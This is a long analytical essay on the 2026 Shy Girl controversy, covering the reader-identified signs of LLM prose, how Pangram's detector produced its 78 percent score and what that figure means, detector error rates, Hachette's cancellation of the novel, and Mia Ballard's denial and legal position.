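*Shy Girl* appeared in February 2025, so any LLM involved must have been available by then. The studies by Reinhart and Russell test models from that period, so they are more useful for assessing *Shy Girl* than for assessing a novel written in late 2026.

Reinhart and colleagues found that much of the style comes from instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Versions of Llama 3 without that training wrote much more like people. Companies tune each new model differently, so its style can change. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) asked six LLMs to imitate the reviews of particular people and found that each kept a recognisable style. Readers who have learned to spot one model's writing may therefore miss text from another.

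The names that AI models favor can change quickly, so a list of tells can soon go out of date. In the articles that Russell and colleagues generated, 63 percent of those by GPT-4o and 70 percent of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet included someone called Emily or Sarah. Hamilton and Mimno generated 20,000 stories with four models in 2026, and nearly 90 percent had a name such as Elias, Mara or Elara, or a stock setting or job such as a lighthouse or a clockmaker. Newer models aren't the only reason for the change, because articles and stories tend to use different names. Neither list includes Gia, Nathan, Kennedy, Cupcake or Turtle, the main characters of *Shy Girl*.

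Human writing is changing as well. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that the complexity of writing on several online platforms became more uniform after ChatGPT's launch. Much of that probably came from people posting text that a chatbot had written or polished. But according to Axios (2026), AI is also changing how people talk, which suggests that they pick up its habits. Someone who reads chatbot prose every day may start to write phrases like "a quiet violence made beautiful" unaided. By early 2025 novelists had had more than two years to pick up such habits, and the longer people read chatbot prose, the less readers can tell from such a phrase who wrote it.

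### Bad prose or machine prose

Many people who disliked the samples did not think AI was needed to explain their flaws. In *Editor weighs in on ShyGirl*, on a writers' forum, Pamela Jo said that a lot of them looked "like just really bad writing". Lincoln Michel of Counter Craft, who thinks the book was probably AI-generated, concedes that "lots of human slop sells too". Horror about captivity and bodily change also tends toward melodrama. Violent adjectives, pounding hearts and ominous silences were common in the genre long before 2022, and models trained on such books can reproduce them.

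Readers who suspect AI reply that they are judging several features together. The Daily Dot concedes that plenty of authors overuse similes or write in threes, but says the combination made the Reddit poster suspicious. Readers who suspect AI also argue that a weak human writer is usually weak in irregular ways, with a dull page here and a misspelled name there, whereas *Shy Girl* keeps the same polish and habits throughout. The reader chandlerks, who bought the book because of the cancellation and knew Frankie's case against it, also found that the language barely changes from moment to moment.

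This is a reasonable argument, but it needs a comparison that the popular accounts don't supply. An author who likes ornate prose will probably use more adjectives, similes and restatement together, so the six tells are not independent pieces of evidence. And 186 uses of "sharp" may be extraordinary or fairly normal for a violent novel with claws and fangs in it. To find out, someone would have to count the word in similar books from before ChatGPT.

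Ballard's first novel, *Sugar*, would be another useful comparison. Ballard says that a different person edited it and that it drew no AI allegations. One reader gave up on it after finding Farrah Fawcett spelled "Farah Faucet", a mistake an LLM would be unlikely to make. Only a few months separate the two books, so if *Sugar* has far fewer of the signs, that would strengthen the case that an LLM had worked on *Shy Girl*, but it would fit Ballard's account of the editing as well as the readers' accusation.

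## The AI detector's score of 78 percent and what it means

Max Spero, founder and chief executive of the detection company Pangram, heard about the accusations and ran the full text of *Shy Girl* through the company's software. In late January 2026 he posted on X that the result was 78 percent AI-generated. The score seemed to show how much of the novel an LLM might have written, which counting similes could not do. Spero later told the New York Times that the book was "largely A.I. generated, or very heavily A.I. assisted". The possibility of heavy AI assistance matters a good deal to Ballard, but the score alone does not indicate it.

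### Which copy each test used

Spero's post, dated January 22 or 23, linked to a public report that showed the tested text. After the cancellation, Audrey Hinson, who writes the newsletter thedreydossier, repeatedly found the web address of OceanofPDF, a site that distributes pirated books, in the report. In an April 3 Wall Street Journal column, James Taranto reported Hinson's discovery and called AI detectors a means of defamation. Pangram does not seem to have responded publicly.

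Using a pirated copy is embarrassing for a company that wants publishers as customers, but it affects the score only if the file differed from the real book. Hinson argues that the text was neither Ballard's original nor Hachette's edition, and that scanning or conversion may have altered it. The first claim goes too far, since a pirated file normally starts as a copy of a published edition, though it is unclear which one this was. The second has some support from Pangram itself. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the technical description of the version released a week before Spero's post, recommends plain text or .docx files over PDFs because software can misread a PDF. It also advises users to remove headers, footers and other clutter first, which would include a pirate site's address repeated through a novel.

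A second test suggests it made little difference. In February, McIlroy asked a friend in Austria for a copy of the UK edition without DRM, the lock that prevents copying an e-book. He converted the file to .docx, removed the bonus section and the bonus story, and sent the rest to Pangram. The company replied overnight that "78.4 percent of the document" was AI-generated.

The origin of McIlroy's file is also unclear. According to a second post by thedreydossier, he told Hinson that the first file wouldn't open and that a second came from another source. His friend said it had been bought. McIlroy also said he had never checked whether it contained Ballard's self-published text or Hachette's. It was probably Hachette's, because the material he removed appears only in the UK edition. Hinson suspects that this file was pirated too, reasoning that unlocked copies of commercial e-books nearly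 always are. That suspicion is fair, but some shops sell e-books without DRM.

The two scores therefore confirm each other much less than they seem to. If both files came from the same edition, Pangram ran one test twice. If they came from different editions, the match shows that Hachette's copy editing hardly changed the result. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that "an independent analysis" found the book largely AI-generated, but both published figures came from Pangram, which sells the detector, and McIlroy first heard of the book from one of its account executives. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth objects to Spero joining in public call-outs that also advertise the product. A commercial motive doesn't make the score wrong, but it makes other people's tests more valuable.

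McIlroy says that two rival services, GPTZero and Originality, supported Pangram's conclusion, but he gives no figures for either. The New York Times ran passages from the novel through several detection tools and reported recurring patterns, including gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many groups of three. It is unclear which edition the passages came from. Detectors like Pangram return scores and labels, so the remark about logic more likely came from a person or a chatbot that read the passages.

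### How the software reaches a score

Pangram's detector is a language model that its makers adapted to classify text rather than write it. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes an early version tested on ten kinds of writing, including books. The developers train the detector to predict whether a human or an AI wrote each text. They pair each human text with a "synthetic mirror", which an LLM writes on the same subject and at about the same length. Because the two differ mainly in who wrote them, the detector can't succeed by learning, say, that restaurant reviews are usually human. The developers then look for human texts that the detector still marks as AI, make mirrors of those and train it again.

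Nobody gives the program a list of signs of AI writing, and it doesn't show which signs it used. The score might reflect the similes in *Shy Girl*, the restated noun phrases or some regularity that no reader would notice. An author who wants to contest a marked passage therefore has no stated reason to argue against.

Version 3.0, released in December 2025, added AI-edited text to the training through a method called EditLens. Pangram says its researchers took human-written news, reviews, educational articles and Reddit stories, and had three LLMs edit them with 303 instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive". They then used cosine distance to measure how far each edited text had moved from its original. Software turns each text into a list of numbers and treats the list as an arrow, and a wider angle between two arrows means the edit changed more. Untouched human text got a 0 and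 fully AI-generated text a 1. The program learned to predict this number from the edited version alone, because a teacher or publisher using the tool won't have the original.

Version 3.1 was probably the one that scored *Shy Girl* in January. According to Emi and colleagues, it handles a long text in these steps:

1. It cuts the text into overlapping windows, because it can read only 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) at once. That is perhaps 750 words.
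2. It scores each window for the amount of AI involvement.
3. Where a score is uncertain, or where neighbouring windows disagree, it cuts finer windows and scores those as well, to find where human text gives way to AI text.
4. It transfers the scores to individual sentences and joins neighbouring sentences with similar scores into longer stretches, smoothing away outliers.
5. It gives each stretch one of four labels: human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated.

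The percentage at the top of a Pangram report is the share of the text that the program marks as AI. The program accepts at most 75,000 characters at a time, far fewer than a novel contains, so Pangram presumably ran *Shy Girl* through it in pieces and combined the results.

### What 78 percent is a percentage of

The percentage in Pangram's reports on *Shy Girl* is the fraction of the text that looks like AI. Such a figure is easy to misread without an explanation. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and reads "98% AI-generated", and asks whether that is the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI.

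Take an invented novel of 80,000 words, and suppose for simplicity that the detector cuts it into 200 equal segments of 400 words. It marks 156 segments as AI. Since 156 divided by 200 is 0.78, the report reads 78 percent. Two quite different books could get this result:

| | Novel A | Novel B |
|---|---|---|
| Segments marked as AI | 156 of 200 | 156 of 200 |
| How those segments came about | An LLM wrote them from a short outline | An LLM rewrote the author's draft and kept half the words |
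| Words supplied by the LLM | 62,400 | 31,200 |
| LLM's share of all the words | 78 percent | 39 percent |
| Reported score | 78 percent | 78 percent |

The score measures how much text the program marked, and a marked segment can still contain a lot of the author's own wording. Emi and colleagues put the program's resolution at about 75 words, so a human sentence between two AI sentences gets the same label as the text around it.

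If the detector wrongly marks one human segment in 1,000, fewer than one in five entirely human novels of this length would contain even one marked segment, and it would be almost impossible for 156 to be marked by chance. On that assumption, the probability that Ballard wrote everything is much lower than the 22 percent that a score of 78 might seem to leave.

But the calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be. If a writer's habits resemble an LLM's, the program may make the same mistake on every page, and all 156 errors would have the same cause. To turn the score into a probability, one would need to know how often complete human novels in a similar style score this high, and how common AI text is among the books that people test.

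The label on each segment is also less reliable than the arithmetic suggests. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer found in July 2026 that a section of about 300 words scored 100 percent AI by itself, while the 5,000-word essay containing it scored 100 percent human. In other trials, the detector labeled AI text inside a human essay as human, and human text inside an AI essay as AI. This is roughly what one would expect from a program that classifies each segment in context and tends to give it the same label as the text around it. So some of the marked text in *Shy Girl* could be Ballard's own, and some of the unmarked 22 percent could have come from an LLM.

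### How often detectors are wrong

AI detectors got their bad reputation in 2023. Indicator, a publication that tested Pangram with 2,154 samples in June 2026, cites a well-known paper that examined 14 other tools and found them "neither accurate nor reliable". Schnell describes another early test, in which Liang and colleagues ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors marked 61.3 percent of the essays as AI, and 89 of the 91 were marked by at least one detector. After the researchers had an AI improve the essays, the average fell to 11.6 percent.

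Hinson cites that result and research on language models' bias against African American English to question the *Shy Girl* score. Both are good reasons to test any detector on many kinds of writers, but they don't measure how a 2026 version of Pangram treats an American novelist. Hinson also says explicitly that the argument is not a claim about how Ballard writes. Pangram reports no errors on the same 91 essays, but that proves little because the essays have been public for years and a company could train on them. Emi and colleagues themselves warn of this problem with published test sets.

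Later independent tests have found the commercial tools much more accurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open-source detector on 1,992 passages in six genres, including novels. Most of the commercial detectors did very well. Pangram's rates of false positives and false negatives (AI texts that a detector passes as human) were both near zero, and mostly stayed low on passages under 50 words and on text processed by a "humanizer", a program meant to disguise AI writing. The other detectors were less consistent on such passages.

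Tests from 2026 point the same way:

- *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) gave Pangram and GPTZero 200 human texts, including news articles and Reddit posts, and neither marked any as AI.
- *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran the newer Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when the researchers expected no AI text. It flagged two.
- *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found no false positives for Pangram 4.1 on fully human documents, and it caught 96.7 percent of the fully AI-written ones.

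These results make it hard to dismiss the *Shy Girl* score by calling the detector worthless. But they are less directly relevant than they look, because most of the texts were short and were not novels. The study of web pages capped each page at 750 words. The closest evidence for whole novels comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues, who scored each book by the share of its windows that a detector flagged. They report a false positive rate of 0.04 percent and a false negative rate of 0.14 percent. A score of 78 is far above their 25 percent cutoff for substantial AI text.

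Pangram's own figures for fiction are also good. Version 3.1 wrongly labeled none of 10,495 long pieces of English creative writing as AI-generated, so the true error rate for similar texts is probably under 0.03 percent. But it mislabeled 3.5 percent of 12,769 human poems, by far the worst result on the company's list. Ballard is a poet as well as a novelist, and admirers of *Shy Girl* praised its lyrical prose. The poetry rate probably doesn't apply to a novel written in paragraphs, but the gap suggests that unusual literary language can cause false positives, and horror written in a poet's style may be rare in the program's training data.

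Not every detector performs as well as Pangram did in these tests. The Irish Times' *After the Shy Girl controversy, where does publishing’s AI problem leave authors* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, describes how Antonio Bricio, an engineering consultant in Mexico, uploaded a chapter of his unpublished science fiction novel to Originality.ai. Bricio says he uses AI only to translate an occasional word from Spanish, but the program reported 100 percent confidence that he had used AI. After he deleted some sentences that had triggered this result, it reported 100 percent confidence that a human had written the chapter. Andrea Bartz, a thriller writer, got a score of 82 percent AI from a checker called Ace, which then offered to "humanise" the text.

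Hinson had a milder experience with Originality.ai, which rated a poem Hinson wrote as a teenager 91 percent human overall but gave some of its lines a 70 percent probability of being AI. These are anecdotes, and people rarely report the many times a detector was right. Still, they weaken part of McIlroy's case, since Originality was one of the two services he used to check Pangram. He treats any detector's report as grounds for a conversation with the author, advises publishers to use at least three services, and adds that all three could be wrong.

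The score also depends on the version of the software. An update in May 2026 changed how the program segments documents of more than 450 words (Pangram, 2026), so a new test of the same *Shy Girl* file might give a different percentage.

### Whether it can tell AI writing from AI editing

A false positive is less of a worry here than in most such disputes, because Ballard says an LLM was used on the text. Friedman makes this point in response to people who think Ballard could sue because there is no hard evidence. Nobody can prove AI use definitively, Friedman argues, but Ballard conceded that AI had a role. The remaining dispute is over whether the LLM started from a human draft and who prompted it. A detector can help a little with the first question.

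EditLens was an attempt to measure the mixing of human and AI writing, which its developers divide into two kinds. In one, a person writes some paragraphs and an LLM writes others, so the text has boundaries between the two. In the other, an LLM rewrites a person's draft, and their contributions become entangled. The wording may then be largely the LLM's, while the events and ideas are the author's. Ballard describes something like the second kind.

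In their own tests, the developers report an F1 score of 90.4 percent for sorting texts into human, AI and mixed. F1 combines the share of texts of a given type that a program finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The score is good for a hard task, but the test covers edits of every strength, and the hardest question in this case concerns only the strongest edits.

In one of Pangram's examples, the company took a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and asked ChatGPT to edit it in three ways. The version cleaned up for a literary journal scored 0.52, which Pangram labelled lightly edited. The version with more vibrant language scored 0.79, or moderately edited. The version rewritten in Ishiguro's style scored 0.89, and Pangram labelled it fully AI, although a person had supplied all of its ideas. In another trial, the score generally rose as the researchers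 applied five successive LLM edits to the same text. An editor who sent each chapter of *Shy Girl* through a chatbot several times could have raised a human draft's score substantially.

Emi and colleagues define "fully AI-generated" to include text that a person wrote first and AI then changed so much that AI became the primary author, so Pangram doesn't regard giving such text that label as an error. A score of 78 percent "AI-generated" is therefore compatible with a person having written a complete draft first.

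The label may have been even broader than that. When the company introduced version 3.0, Pangram (2025) explained that people without a subscription would see moderately AI-assisted text labeled as AI-generated. It isn't clear whether the public report on *Shy Girl* used this simpler setting, but if it did, the 78 percent could include passages in which an LLM had only adjusted the tone or added some detail. The company calls drawing the exact line between its categories "more of an art than a science". By May 2026 it had rescaled its scores so that 0.75 and above meant AI, according to its description of version 3.3 (Pangram, 2026).

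Light editing is a much less plausible explanation. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested an openly available version of EditLens on texts that LLMs had polished to different degrees. EditLens detected 7.8 percent of the texts with the slightest polish, 12.9 percent with minor polish and 65.1 percent with major polish. Most lightly corrected text therefore passes as human, so a score of 78 would be very surprising if Ballard's acquaintance had used AI only to fix commas and spelling. To fit the result, the editing must have rewritten most of the book, which would be hard for an author to miss when the file came back. This is a problem for Ballard's account, but it doesn't show what Ballard knew or how closely Ballard read the edited version before uploading it.

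*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors had very low false-positive rates when only "AI" labels were counted, but much higher rates when "mixed" labels were also counted. This suggests that the detectors are most reliable on text that is wholly human or wholly AI, and least reliable on a mix of the two, which is what Ballard says *Shy Girl* is.

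Other methods might reveal more than a single percentage does. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates separately how much of a text an LLM edited and how strongly it changed those parts, because different combinations can produce the same overall amount of editing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares human, AI-generated and AI-edited writing on 14 measurable features of style. It finds that text LLMs write from scratch shares a profile that text they edit does not. If *Shy Girl* closely matched that profile, this would count at least modestly against the explanation that AI was used to edit the novel rather than write it. Nobody seems to have published results from either method for the novel. The second paper also finds "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, but that kind of clue is of little use in a first-person horror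 novel.

Even a perfect detector could not identify who used AI, because it receives only the finished text. If Ballard pasted a draft into a chatbot and asked for richer prose, the words would be the same as if an acquaintance had pasted in that draft with the same request. An editor might also have gone beyond editing and generated whole new scenes, in which case part of the book would be AI-generated and Ballard could still be telling the truth.

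The most useful missing evidence is the draft from before the edit. Anyone who had it could compare it line by line with the edited version and measure how much the editing changed, as Pangram's researchers did with their training texts. The draft would also show whether there was a finished novel to edit.

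## How Hachette came to cancel the book, February to March 2026

By the end of January 2026, the YouTube video about *Shy Girl* and Pangram's score were public. Hachette had said nothing, and Orbit still planned to publish the novel in the US that spring. Hachette cancelled the book seven weeks later, a day after the New York Times contacted it.

### How the story reached the Times

In early February, McIlroy was discussing publishing with Asia Laird, a recently hired account executive at Pangram. Laird mentioned that social media was full of allegations about *Shy Girl* and sent him a link to a Reddit thread. McIlroy saw a story in it and a chance to point out that publishers were quietly adopting AI tools while professing principles that seemed to rule them out. He did not contact Hachette because that would have alerted the company, and he could find no way to reach Ballard except through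 Hachette.

He considered offering the piece to Publishers Weekly, where he is a contributing editor, but says the magazine no longer runs substantial investigations. Instead he went to John Maher, news editor of the New York Times Book Review and one of his former editors. Maher told him that his work as an industry consultant disqualified him from writing the story, and assigned it to Alexandra Alter, who covers publishing for the paper. Alter first emailed him on February 6, so the Times must have taken up the story within a few days of Laird's remark.

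Emails and phone calls followed for about five weeks. McIlroy passed on the detector results, the differences between the two editions and what he had found out about Ballard. He worried that the article would come out after the American release, or that the paper would lose interest, and he nudged Alter several times.

### March 18 and 19

The Times approached Hachette on Wednesday, March 18, with what it described as evidence that the novel appeared to be AI-generated. On Thursday Hachette said that Orbit would not publish the US edition and that it would discontinue the British one. By that afternoon the book was gone from Amazon and Hachette's website, according to the Times report that SHuSH quotes. The Independent reports that Hachette removed it from both. Ballard emailed her denial to the Times late that night, after Hachette had announced its decision.

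The paper ran a short news report and then a longer article by Alter, which drew more than 700 comments. By Friday, Goodreads had disabled reviews of the novel, as litlaughluv noted.

Sources disagree about when the American edition was due. Orbit had promised it for April 2026. A version of Hachette Book Group's page for the book gives April 7, and Hachette's academic catalogue gives April 21. The book page carries an offer on holiday deliveries, so that version probably dates from December 2025. Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026), a summary of the Times and Wall Street Journal reports, gives May 19, and The Washington Times (2026) also says May. All three dates are Tuesdays, the usual day for new books in the US, so none looks like a typing error. The release had most likely slipped to May 19 by the time of the cancellation, and the April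 dates remained on pages that nobody had updated. It isn't clear when or why Hachette moved the date.

Accounts differ on what Hachette's decision to "discontinue" the book meant for British copies. The Daily Beast's *Publisher Pulls Horror Novel After Readers Raise Major Problem* said that Hachette would pull the book from sale in the UK, and The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* described it as already gone from British shops. But litlaughluv wrote the day after the announcement that printed copies were still on sale and that Hachette planned no further printing. None of these accounts mentions a recall or pulping. Hachette probably stopped printing and supplying the book and let shops sell the copies they had.

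### What Hachette said and left out

Hachette's public explanation was short. A spokeswoman told the Times that the company "remains committed to protecting original creative expression and storytelling", and mentioned its rules on original work and AI disclosure. The company said Orbit had made its decision after a thorough and lengthy review of the text. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by The Daily Beast, reported that Hachette and Orbit had conducted a "lengthy investigation" into how the book was written.

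An editor can review a text alone, but finding out how someone wrote it normally means asking the author for drafts and talking to whoever edited it. Hachette has not said that it did either.

Hachette also published no findings from the review, and hasn't said when it began, who carried it out or whether they used detection software. Lincoln Michel of Counter Craft wrote the next day that it was unclear how anyone had determined that AI was used, and litlaughluv complained that by cancelling the book without a definitive statement either way, Hachette had left the blame with Ballard. The company did not immediately answer The Daily Dot. When Publishers Weekly asked the Big Five for comment the following week, only Penguin Random House replied.

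Some news reports went further than Hachette's quoted statements, which contain no conclusion that the book was AI-generated. The A.V. Club, citing the Times, wrote that Hachette had concluded that large portions of the book were AI-generated. The same article's subheading says that large portions "were passed through an AI", which is much closer to Ballard's own account of the editing. The trade newsletter Publishers Lunch treated the question as settled in its headline, *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026).

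Hachette may well have believed that an LLM wrote the novel, but it could also have cancelled because it couldn't rule that out, or because the controversy had made the book unsellable. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that limits on authors' use of AI tend to reflect "a market position rather than purely an ethical principle", and that Hachette became concerned once readers and reviewers pushed back. Michel thinks the reasons were both ethical and commercial, and compares the case to a publisher dropping a plagiarised book. In his view, publishing slop damages a publisher's reputation with authors and the press, even if few readers notice who published a book.

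### A lengthy review and a one-day decision

The cancellation came one day after the Times got in touch, which is hard to square with a "lengthy" review. SHuSH suggests that the whole analysis took place within those 24 hours. That would have been possible, since Pangram returned its result on McIlroy's copy overnight and an editor could read a 352-page novel in a day, but people wouldn't ordinarily call a one-day review lengthy.

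Hachette may have started its review before the Times approached it, since the accusations had been loud for about seven weeks by then, beginning in late January. An earlier review might also explain why the American release moved from April to May. This is weak evidence, because publishers move release dates for many reasons and Hachette may have moved this one before the video appeared. The company also kept the British edition on sale until March 19, though it may still have been deciding what to do.

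McIlroy has wondered whether the Times took so long because it was giving Hachette time to prepare a response. He notes that this doesn't fit the Times's account, in which Hachette pulled the book within a day of first hearing from the newspaper.

Perhaps the most likely explanation is that people at Hachette had been looking into the book without reaching a decision, and the questions from the Times forced one. Jane Friedman, quoted in Counter Craft, thought the company appeared to have cancelled only after the paper presented its evidence. Hachette seems to have disliked that impression. It told Publishers Lunch that Orbit "decided to cancel the book…prior to article". That must be true, since the article reported the decision, but it leaves open whether Orbit decided before or after the Times made contact on Wednesday. The only evidence for the earlier review is Hachette's own account.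 A dated message from February, to Ballard or between colleagues, would confirm it.

### Whether it was the first such case

The Times said *Shy Girl* seemed to be the first commercial novel that a big publisher had withdrawn because of evidence of AI use. This excludes the self-published romances with chatbot replies left in them, which had no major publisher. Michel points out that several earlier books contained text from LLMs, but their authors had disclosed this to both publisher and reader.

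Other versions of the claim are looser. litlaughluv calls it the first time one of the Big Five had proactively cancelled a book before its release date. Only the American edition was cancelled before release, as British readers had been able to buy the novel for four months, and "proactively" gives Hachette too much credit.

The claim holds up reasonably well with its original qualifications, and none of the reports on the cancellation mentions an earlier case. But it can only cover cases that became public. A publisher that becomes suspicious of a manuscript before announcing it can quietly let the deal lapse, and neither side has much reason to talk about it. Michel says every editor he knows had been hoping the first big scandal would not involve one of their own books, which suggests they thought it could.

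### McIlroy's complaint and Pangram's part in the story

McIlroy says Maher assured him the reporting would credit him with bringing the story to the paper. The short report quoted him and the long one mentioned him in passing, but neither identified him as the source. When he complained, Maher acknowledged his frustration and offered to support an opinion piece. McIlroy submitted one that Saturday, but the opinion editor was already working with another writer on a similar idea. This is McIlroy's account, and the Times does not seem to have given its own.

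SHuSH, written by a friend of McIlroy's, agrees that he deserved credit. It says the longer article leaves the impression that Pangram and the Times had run the novel through detectors on their own initiative. It also argues that the Times didn't really break the story, and that Frankie, who made the YouTube video, also deserved credit.

The missing credit also kept readers from learning how the Times found the story. Alter's article quotes Pangram's founder, Max Spero, as an expert who heard the claims about the book and tested it. It does not explain that the Times learned of the book through a conversation with one of Spero's employees, whose job title suggests that she sells the software. McIlroy, who passed the story from her to the Times, had known Spero for a couple of years and had "a lot of faith" in his technical approach. Maher had considered McIlroy's consulting work enough of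 a conflict to stop him from writing the article, so it would have been consistent to tell readers how he and Pangram were involved.

A company that sells AI detection gains from a scandal about undetected AI, so Requarth's objection to detection firms joining public call-outs applies here too. Pangram doesn't appear to have commented on how the story began. Still, its role was fairly modest. By McIlroy's account, Laird passed on gossip that was already public, and nothing McIlroy describes suggests a planned campaign. Readers had made the accusations without Pangram's help, and the Times ran its own tests.

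### Whether Hachette had to cancel

McIlroy has been harder on Hachette than on Ballard. He accuses the company of throwing its author "under the bus" without giving her a chance to defend herself in public, and tells it to own its mistake. He argues that Hachette could have published the novel with a clear advisory and let readers judge it.

The proposal has some appeal, since plenty of people had enjoyed the book and litlaughluv heard from many who intended to read it regardless. But it is hard to see how Hachette could have worded the advisory. Writers who used LLMs in earlier books had chosen to disclose it, while Ballard denied having used AI at all. A notice that the novel contained AI-generated text would have been an accusation that Hachette has never publicly made, and a notice that it *might* contain some would have printed the suspicion on every copy. McIlroy himself thinks that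 an accused author deserves a presumption of innocence, which fits poorly with a warning label. Publishers also worry that they can't protect AI-generated text by copyright, and an advisory would have raised the question of which pages Hachette owned.

Postponing the book would have avoided most of these problems. Orbit had two months before the American release and could have announced a delay, asked Ballard for the draft from before the edit, and contacted the person who edited the book. Jennifer Weltz, a literary agent, told Publishers Weekly that the failure was one of "communication and transparency". Neither Hachette nor Ballard has said that Hachette asked her about the draft or the editing.

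## Mia Ballard's denial and what followed for her

Ballard's public defence consists of two short statements. She posted a comment under Frankie's YouTube video in January 2026, which has since disappeared, and she emailed the New York Times on the night of March 19, after Hachette had announced its decision.

### What she said

In the January comment, Ballard said she had written the book entirely by herself and that an associate had then done a lot of editing and formatting, according to The A.V. Club. She could not guarantee that an editor had not used AI, litlaughluv reports.

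The email was firmer. Cavender reports in *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use* that Ballard told the Times she had not used AI, but an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published version had. The Washington Times adds that this happened without her knowledge. She said she couldn't explain how the editing was done because she was pursuing legal action. News reports paraphrase nearly all of this. In the one sentence they quote in full, she describes the effect on her and says that her name is ruined "for something I didn't even personally do".

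Later accounts describe the editor differently. Publishers Weekly calls them a friend, and Foster calls them a freelance editor. The difference matters because an editor Ballard hired probably left some record of the job, such as a contract or invoice, while a friend doing a favour may not have. The reports closest to the email use "acquaintance" and "hired", so those are the safer terms. Nobody has publicly named the editor, and none of the published accounts includes their side.

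Bini writes in *Typing or prompting?* that Ballard first denied any use of AI and later suggested that a friend might have used ChatGPT. These positions are compatible, since a writer can be sure of her own work but unsure of an editor's. In January Ballard couldn't rule out that an editor had used AI, and by March she said that one, an acquaintance, had. She may have asked the acquaintance in the meantime, but she hasn't said so.

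In *Is SHY GIRL really AI slop?*, Roberts and Adams, lawyers who also work as literary agents, doubt that Ballard knows what the editor used. They suggest it might only have been Grammarly, a proofreading program that now has AI features. But Pangram's score of 78 percent would be hard to explain if the program only corrected typing errors.

### How the account holds up

The best support for Ballard would be the manuscript from before the edit, ideally in a file whose version history shows her writing it over weeks or months. The editor's tracked changes would show which sentences were new. Messages and a payment record would confirm that the edit took place, and the editor's chatbot history would show what the editor asked for.

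Ballard has published none of this. She has a respectable reason, since lawyers commonly tell clients to keep quiet before a case, and Roberts and Adams think she had already said too much, but that reason becomes less persuasive the longer no case appears.

The main difficulty with Ballard's account is how much the editor must have changed. Foster argues that if an LLM rewrote most of the book, Ballard either knowingly accepted the rewrite or failed to recognise that her own work had changed drastically. In *Who takes the fall when controversy strikes?*, the newsletter writer acktar finds her story possible but unconvincing, because it implies that she neither checked the result nor asked anyone else to.

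If an acquaintance had replaced most of Ballard's sentences that winter, she would also have had a second chance to notice. Hachette had the text copy-edited in 2025, and authors normally approve copy edits and read proofs. Areen Ali, the Wildfire editor, spoke of refining the novel with her. Ballard would probably have reread the replacements within months, and could have offered Wildfire her own draft instead.

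Perhaps the most believable version of her account is that she saw the changes, took them for ordinary editing and liked them. Foster points out that developmental editors sometimes rewrite sentences and substantially alter an author's voice without anyone considering the book less original. Ballard had published only one novel before this and had no agent to tell her what was normal. Nothing reported from her email contradicts this, since she denied knowing about the AI but did not deny knowing that the text had changed.

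Some readers also distrust her because of an August 2025 interview with the website Bookstr, in which she said that Gia's transformation is "not just physical, it's psychological". Readers often take this kind of contrast as a sign of AI. litlaughluv thinks a chatbot clearly wrote the answer, but concedes that the style doesn't confirm it. Even if a chatbot did write it, that would show only that Ballard was willing to use AI for publicity some months after the novel came out.

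Ballard may be held responsible for the text even if everything in her email is true. She approved it, published it under her own name and sold it to Wildfire as her work. Depending on the contract's wording, an author can break a promise that a book is original without knowing it.

Holloway, in *Hachette Pulls Horror Novel Over AI Allegations; Author Sues Publisher*, compares the case to sports doping scandals in which the athlete blames a coach but is publicly disgraced anyway. The comparison fits the disgrace better than the blame, because anti-doping rules warn athletes that they are responsible for whatever is in their bodies. Foster complains that publishing contracts don't tell authors what happens if an outside editor secretly uses AI.

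### No lawsuit on record

There is no sign that Ballard has filed a lawsuit against anyone. Holloway, who writes for the Alliance of Independent Authors, reported soon after the cancellation that Ballard "is now suing Hachette", and Bini also names Hachette as the target. Neither gives a court, a case number or a filing date.

Ballard told the Times she would not discuss the editing because of the legal action, which suggests a dispute with the editor, though Publishers Weekly quotes her as "pursuing legal action" and names no defendant. The Washington Times says only that she planned to take legal action. She may have hired a lawyer, sent a demand letter or reached a settlement, none of which would necessarily leave a public record.

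Ballard faced the only legal demand that anyone has described in detail. litlaughluv quotes a forum post, possibly by Ballard, which says the painter Whyn Lewis had asked her to disclose all royalties from the book because of the unlicensed cover. As far as Roberts and Adams know, that dispute is unresolved.

Roberts and Adams think the editor is most exposed to a legal claim. Ballard would have to prove what she and the editor had agreed, that using AI broke the agreement, and that this made her lose the Hachette deal. A written ban on AI would greatly help her case. Without one, the editor could reply that Ballard had accepted the work and published it.

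A case against Hachette would depend on a contract that outsiders haven't seen. Roberts and Adams say the company could be legally exposed if it were shown both that Ballard hadn't used AI and that the editor's use was insignificant. The second condition is harder to meet, given the detector results.

### The claims that Taranto suggested

In his Wall Street Journal column, James Taranto suggested that Ballard might sue her accusers for defamation, tortious interference and copyright infringement. She would face serious obstacles with each.

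To win a defamation case in the US, Ballard would have to show that someone published a false statement of fact about her, that it damaged her reputation and that the person was at fault. Carelessness is generally enough to prove fault if the plaintiff is a private individual. But a court might treat a novelist in a public controversy as a public figure, and she would then have to prove that the accuser knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true.

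Proving falsity might be even harder, because Pangram's software did return 78 percent, and its founder, Max Spero, conceded that the book might be heavily AI-assisted, which is close to Ballard's own account. She would have a stronger claim against someone who stated outright that she had prompted a chatbot to write the novel.

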